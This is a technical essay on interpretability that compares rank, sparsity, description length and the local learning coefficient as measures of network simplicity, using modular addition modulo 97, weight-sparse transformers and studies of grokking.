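Adding a second frequency raises the rank to 4 and can greatly increase the margin. With f = 1 and f = 10, it is about 0.2, roughly a hundred times as large. Adding all 48 frequencies and a constant gives the permutation matrix exactly:

$$P_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{97}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{f=1}^{48}\cos\frac{2\pi f(i+j-k)}{97}\Big).$$

A network can answer every question correctly using any selection of these frequencies, so its table can have rank 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 96, or 97 with the constant. The explanation hardly grows as the rank rises, because the computation is the same for every frequency.

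Rank three is enough if each table is read by itself, with a positive entry meaning yes and a negative entry meaning no. Subtracting 0.999 from the single-frequency scores leaves positive entries only where i + j equals k. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) proves that three is the minimum for a table with +1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, at any size from 4 × 4 up. Reordering the columns doesn't change this minimum, so the randomly shuffled table also has a rank-three substitute, and we can't use low rank to tell a rule from a list here either.

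### A comparison with a built-in limit

A 2026 forum post compared bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks (ReLU replaces negative sums with zero) on addition and multiplication modulo 97. The site automatically rejected the post under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models. The reported measurements come from one random seed, though the writer says other seeds gave similar results.

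For multiplication, the post says the bilinear network needed only about 25 directions to capture 90 per cent of a table's energy. For the ReLU network, it reports more than 90 directions in one place and about twice the bilinear figure in another. It says the bilinear design found a simpler solution.

But all three networks represented each number by a list of 32 numbers, its embedding. The bilinear network's table for answer k therefore has the form

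$$M_k = E\,B_k\,E^T,$$

where E is the 97 × 32 table of embeddings and B_k is a 32 × 32 matrix. However one trains this network, the rank of M_k can't exceed 32. Needing 25 of 32 possible directions isn't especially concentrated, since a random 32 × 32 matrix would need only about 16. The ReLU network has no such limit, because its nonlinearity can raise the rank of its output table above 32.

The post also judges the two tasks by opposite standards. For addition, it praises the bilinear network for spreading its energy over many Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the different waves in a table), and treats the ReLU network's concentration on a few frequencies as messier. The bilinear network's entropy is 4.33, close to the permutation matrix's 4.57. For multiplication, the post praises concentration, even though the exact multiplication table for every answer except 0 has 96 equal singular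 values. By the standard used for addition, low rank should therefore count against the bilinear network.

The claim that the bilinear network learned almost exactly the ideal addition table can't be right either, because a matrix of rank 32 misses at least two thirds of the energy of a 97 × 97 permutation matrix (by the Eckart–Young theorem). The post's measurements don't show which design learns simpler computations. A fairer test would use embeddings at least 97 numbers wide, apply one standard to both tasks and report results from several seeds.

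Similar limits are common in language models. An attention head with 64 dimensions can score every pair among 50,000 words, but the table of scores before softmax has rank at most 64. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to judge without knowing the limit set by the architecture. The networks in Gross and colleagues' compact proofs also had a limit of 32, but their attention matrices had a stable rank of 1.000, so the limit does not explain why their rank was so low.

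### What other measures call simple

Other measures of simplicity include the number of non-zero weights, the length of the shortest description and the local learning coefficient. The last of these measures how quickly the set of good weight settings around a solution shrinks as one demands a lower loss. For single tables modulo 97, they disagree:

| Measure | Table for i + j = k | Randomly shuffled table | Table of cosine scores |
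|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 97 | 97 | 2 |
| Non-zero entries, out of 9,409 | 97 | 97 | 9,409 |
| Short description | One rule and k | About 505 bits | One formula, f and k |
| Learning coefficient, table stored as a product of two matrices | 4,704.5 | 4,704.5 | 192 |

Only the description length separates the rule from the random shuffle.

### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI to predict Python code, with most of the models' weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

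For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, then counted the circuit's non-zero weights. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

One complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

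A small circuit for nested brackets gave a stronger test of understanding, because researchers used it to predict how the model would handle unfamiliar inputs. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

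The approach has serious limits. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

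*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights have individual explanations, far more than in dense models.

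None of this requires low rank. A permutation matrix with 1,000 rows has full rank, and only one in 1,000 of its entries is non-zero, the same fraction as in the sparsest of these models.

### When low rank and sparsity conflict

A matrix is both low-rank and sparse when it has a few important directions and each involves only a few inputs and outputs. For example, a matrix that adds up three of its 1,000 inputs and sends the total to two outputs has rank one and only six non-zero entries. A matrix that connects many inputs to outputs one by one, like the permutation matrix, is sparse but has high rank. When a few directions each involve every input, as in the cosine scores, the matrix has low rank but is not sparse.

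Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, but rotating them doesn't change the rank. Any matrix of rank r has r non-zero entries when written in terms of its singular vectors, and no other coordinates can give fewer. The cosine table has 9,409 non-zero entries in the original coordinates but two when written in terms of its singular vectors. Counting zeros is therefore useful only if the coordinates are meaningful. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that sparse weights give sparse circuits if one takes the model's neurons and residual channels (the individual numbers passed between layers) as its features.

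A limit on rank can make sparsity impossible. The ideal matrix for copying three features is the 3 × 3 identity, which has only three non-zero entries. In the earlier triangle example, compressing the features to two dimensions produced a matrix with nine non-zero entries, six of them interference.

A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes the same problem in language models. Even if researchers knew the right features, the model would read and write them through low-dimensional projections. These projections can create large weights between features that never occur together in the data.

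### Description length

Description length depends on what the reader already knows. Listing the positions of 97 ones among 9,409 entries, one by one, takes about 1,280 bits. If the reader knows that the table is a permutation matrix, about 505 bits are enough to identify it among the 97! possibilities. If the reader also knows the addition rule, only k has to be specified, which takes 7 bits.

Low rank doesn't guarantee a short description either. The cosine table takes 388 numbers to write as two columns and two rows. At 16 bits each, that is about 6,200 bits, much longer than the list for the shuffled permutation matrix. The description becomes short only when someone notices that the numbers follow a sine wave.

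No program can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers use approximations. They often test these on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) estimates complexity by coarsening a network's weights and compressing them. The estimate rises as the network memorises and falls when it starts to generalise.

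Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found a similar fall in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four size groups, cut the resulting tables into 4 × 4 blocks and summed the blocks' estimated complexity. The total dropped sharply as the model began to generalise and its embeddings settled into a ring. However, a measure based on small blocks captures only local patterns, and merely reordering the neurons can change it. A model of this size is also an unusual choice for such a small task.

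Effective rank can keep changing after a network already answers correctly. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the embedding matrix kept falling for about 20,000 training steps after generalisation began. Its final value also depended on how large the researchers allowed the weights to become. Measuring effective rank as soon as accuracy rose would therefore overstate its final value.

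### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by asking how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. In the simplest case, as ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the allowed error takes about λ more bits to specify the weights. For a network with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so reducing ε by a factor of 16 also reduces the volume by a factor of 16. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼ and the volume only halves.

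*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this to description length. With n training examples, the leading term for the model's complexity is λ log n. The coefficient λ stays the same under smooth, reversible changes to how the weights are written. However, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls it "extremely unintuitive".

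That paper also shows why low rank can reduce the coefficient. Suppose a network stores a 97 × 97 table as W₂W₁, with r numbers passing between the two matrices, where r is the table's rank. Inserting any invertible r × r matrix G and its inverse leaves the product unchanged:

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G)(G^{-1}W_1).$$

The two matrices have 194r entries, but r² degrees of freedom can vary without changing the matrices' product. If the loss is the squared error over all entries of the table, the coefficient is half the number of remaining degrees of freedom, or r(194 − r)/2. This gives 192 for the cosine table and 4,704.5 for each of the two permutation matrices. The addition rule does not enter the calculation because this network cannot share weights among the 97 cases.

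Networks that learn the whole task can share weights. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) estimated the coefficient for such networks and found that it distinguished learning a rule from memorising a list. It grew in proportion to p in networks that had learned addition modulo p, but roughly in proportion to p², as does the number of facts to remember, in networks that had memorised a random operation.

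The coefficient barely changed with rank, however. For the largest p tested, networks learned between four and seven separate circuits, each using the sine and cosine of one frequency. The circuits in each network therefore used between 8 and 14 dimensions in total, but the networks' coefficients were all within about 10 per cent of one another. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect this to hold only for a middle range of regularisation strengths.

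In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that for networks whose outputs have the form xᵀQx, the coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned addition. By contrast, larger networks in the earlier study had only slightly higher coefficients.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a network moves from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. Their estimates of the coefficient for p = 53, averaged over 100 random seeds, peaked and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved. But their formulas don't always fit this account. For p = 97 and 1,024 hidden units, the general formula gives the generalising solution a coefficient of 148,480, while the memorising solution's coefficient is at most 49,664.

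The generalising solution is certain to have the lower coefficient only if it effectively uses 64 hidden units or fewer. Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions that use fewer units than the network has, and say their general formula may overstate the coefficient of a trained network. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising figure is calculated with the first layer's weights fixed, while the generalising figure is calculated with both layers free to vary.
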